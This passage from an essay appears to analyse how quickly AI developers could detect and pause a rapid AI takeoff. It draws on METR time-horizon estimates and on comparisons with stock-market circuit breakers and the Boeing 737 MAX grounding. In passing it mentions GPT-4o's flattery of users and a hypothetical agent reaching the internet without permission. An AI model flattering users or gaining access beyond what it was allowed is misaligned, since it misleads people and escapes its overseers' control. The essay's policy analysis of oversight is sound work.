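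People who follow AI for a living have also missed the change. Three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. She had guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks a new model had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. METR's later figure of 27 hours came from a new and harder set of tasks, so it can't be used to check her January forecast. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough to contain more than three doublings.

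Secrecy adds to the delay. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic has a real reason for them, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could speed up every developer's work. But they also mean a small group of insiders would know first, as Bostrom expected.

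People may disagree on what the evidence means even when they have all of it. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. Narayanan points out that productivity gains are obvious at once, but true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He uses this to question claims of an explosion, but it would also make it hard to warn of one in time.

A response shouldn't wait until people agree that a takeoff has begun. Developers could instead tie it to a narrower event that they can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, though this would sometimes stop work over something harmless.

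### What preparation changes

Companies and governments can settle in advance what will trigger a response, who may order it, and what rivals will do. This removes most of the time needed to decide and agree. It doesn't reduce detection time, because somebody or something must still notice that the trigger has occurred.

The table applies this to recorded cases by taking out the decision stage.

| Case | Recorded time | With the decision settled beforehand | Remaining delay |
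|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 5 days | About 4 days | Mostly detection |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 3 to 4 days | Just over 2 days | Mostly detection |
| Claude's routing error | 30 days | About 4 weeks | Almost all detection |

Preparation would have shortened the withdrawal of Fable, but not quite enough to fit a two-day window, and would hardly have helped with Claude. It can save much more time when somebody has noticed the problem but doesn't act. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have stopped its test on June 27, 13 days before the break-in.

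Agreeing on a pause in advance could save even more time in a joint response. Suppose that, in the takeoff with *r* = 0.5, developers recognise the danger after three months, when the best horizon has grown from 27 hours to about 46. If they then need 78 days to agree on a pause, the horizon reaches about 119 hours before they stop. If they have already agreed, they can stop near 46 hours, with more than four of the 7.2 months still to go.

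Someone still has to choose what would trigger a stop. Narayanan suggests that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, is a more useful target for regulation than the amount of computing power or a vague idea of superintelligence. Rivals could agree, for example, to stop if embedded evaluators found that any of them was running such a loop. They would first need to define a closed loop, and Narayanan finds it unclear what even the top level of Anthropic's automation chart would look like in practice.

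### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges have a joint pause that works in minutes. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they all normally stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On March 9, 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell 7% and trading stopped about four minutes after the market opened.

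Nobody had to hold a meeting to halt trading, because computers track the index continuously, the limit is a number in a published rule, and every exchange follows the same rule. The four-minute response depended on about a year of preparation between the crash of October 1987 and the exchanges' first circuit breakers, and on many later revisions.

Frontier AI has no shared measure that could trigger a pause the way the S&P 500 triggers trading halts. OpenAI and Anthropic can't agree on whether perplexity is suitable, and each calculates it with its own code. Exchanges also answer to a regulator that can punish them for trading through a halt. A 15-minute halt costs them little, whereas a pause long enough to repair a model could last weeks.

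A badly chosen trigger can encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the system that same week. The limits were so close together that investors had a reason to sell quickly before trading stopped. AI developers near a capability limit might similarly rush to finish a training run before the pause began.

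### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a closer comparison for an ordered withdrawal. A new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the European Union on March 12, and the United States on March 13. American regulators let it fly again on November 18, 2020.

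| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| First crash to second crash | 132 days |
| Second crash to American grounding | 3 days |
| American grounding to permission to fly | 616 days |

As with Fable 5, stopping the flights took far less time than agreeing on how to resume them safely. Regulators grounded the plane 135 days after the first crash, but after the second they acted about as fast as the officials who withdrew Fable. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Like OpenAI's staff on June 27, the regulators had a warning but no rule that made stopping the default.

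Amodei wants to regulate frontier models somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft, with testing before release and the power to block or reverse a release. Aviation shows that this can work quickly, because the regulators who grounded a Boeing plane already had the authority to do so and knew who was flying it. But they only had to stop one product from one manufacturer. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, kept building and selling planes, so the case doesn't show how fast competitors could stop together.

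The 737 MAX was no more capable in March than in October, so each week of delay added roughly the same risk as the week before. By contrast, if METR's trend held, the best AI models' time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.3 in the 135 days that American regulators took to ground the plane. Aircraft also can't be copied, and a grounded plane can't take off without somebody to fly it.
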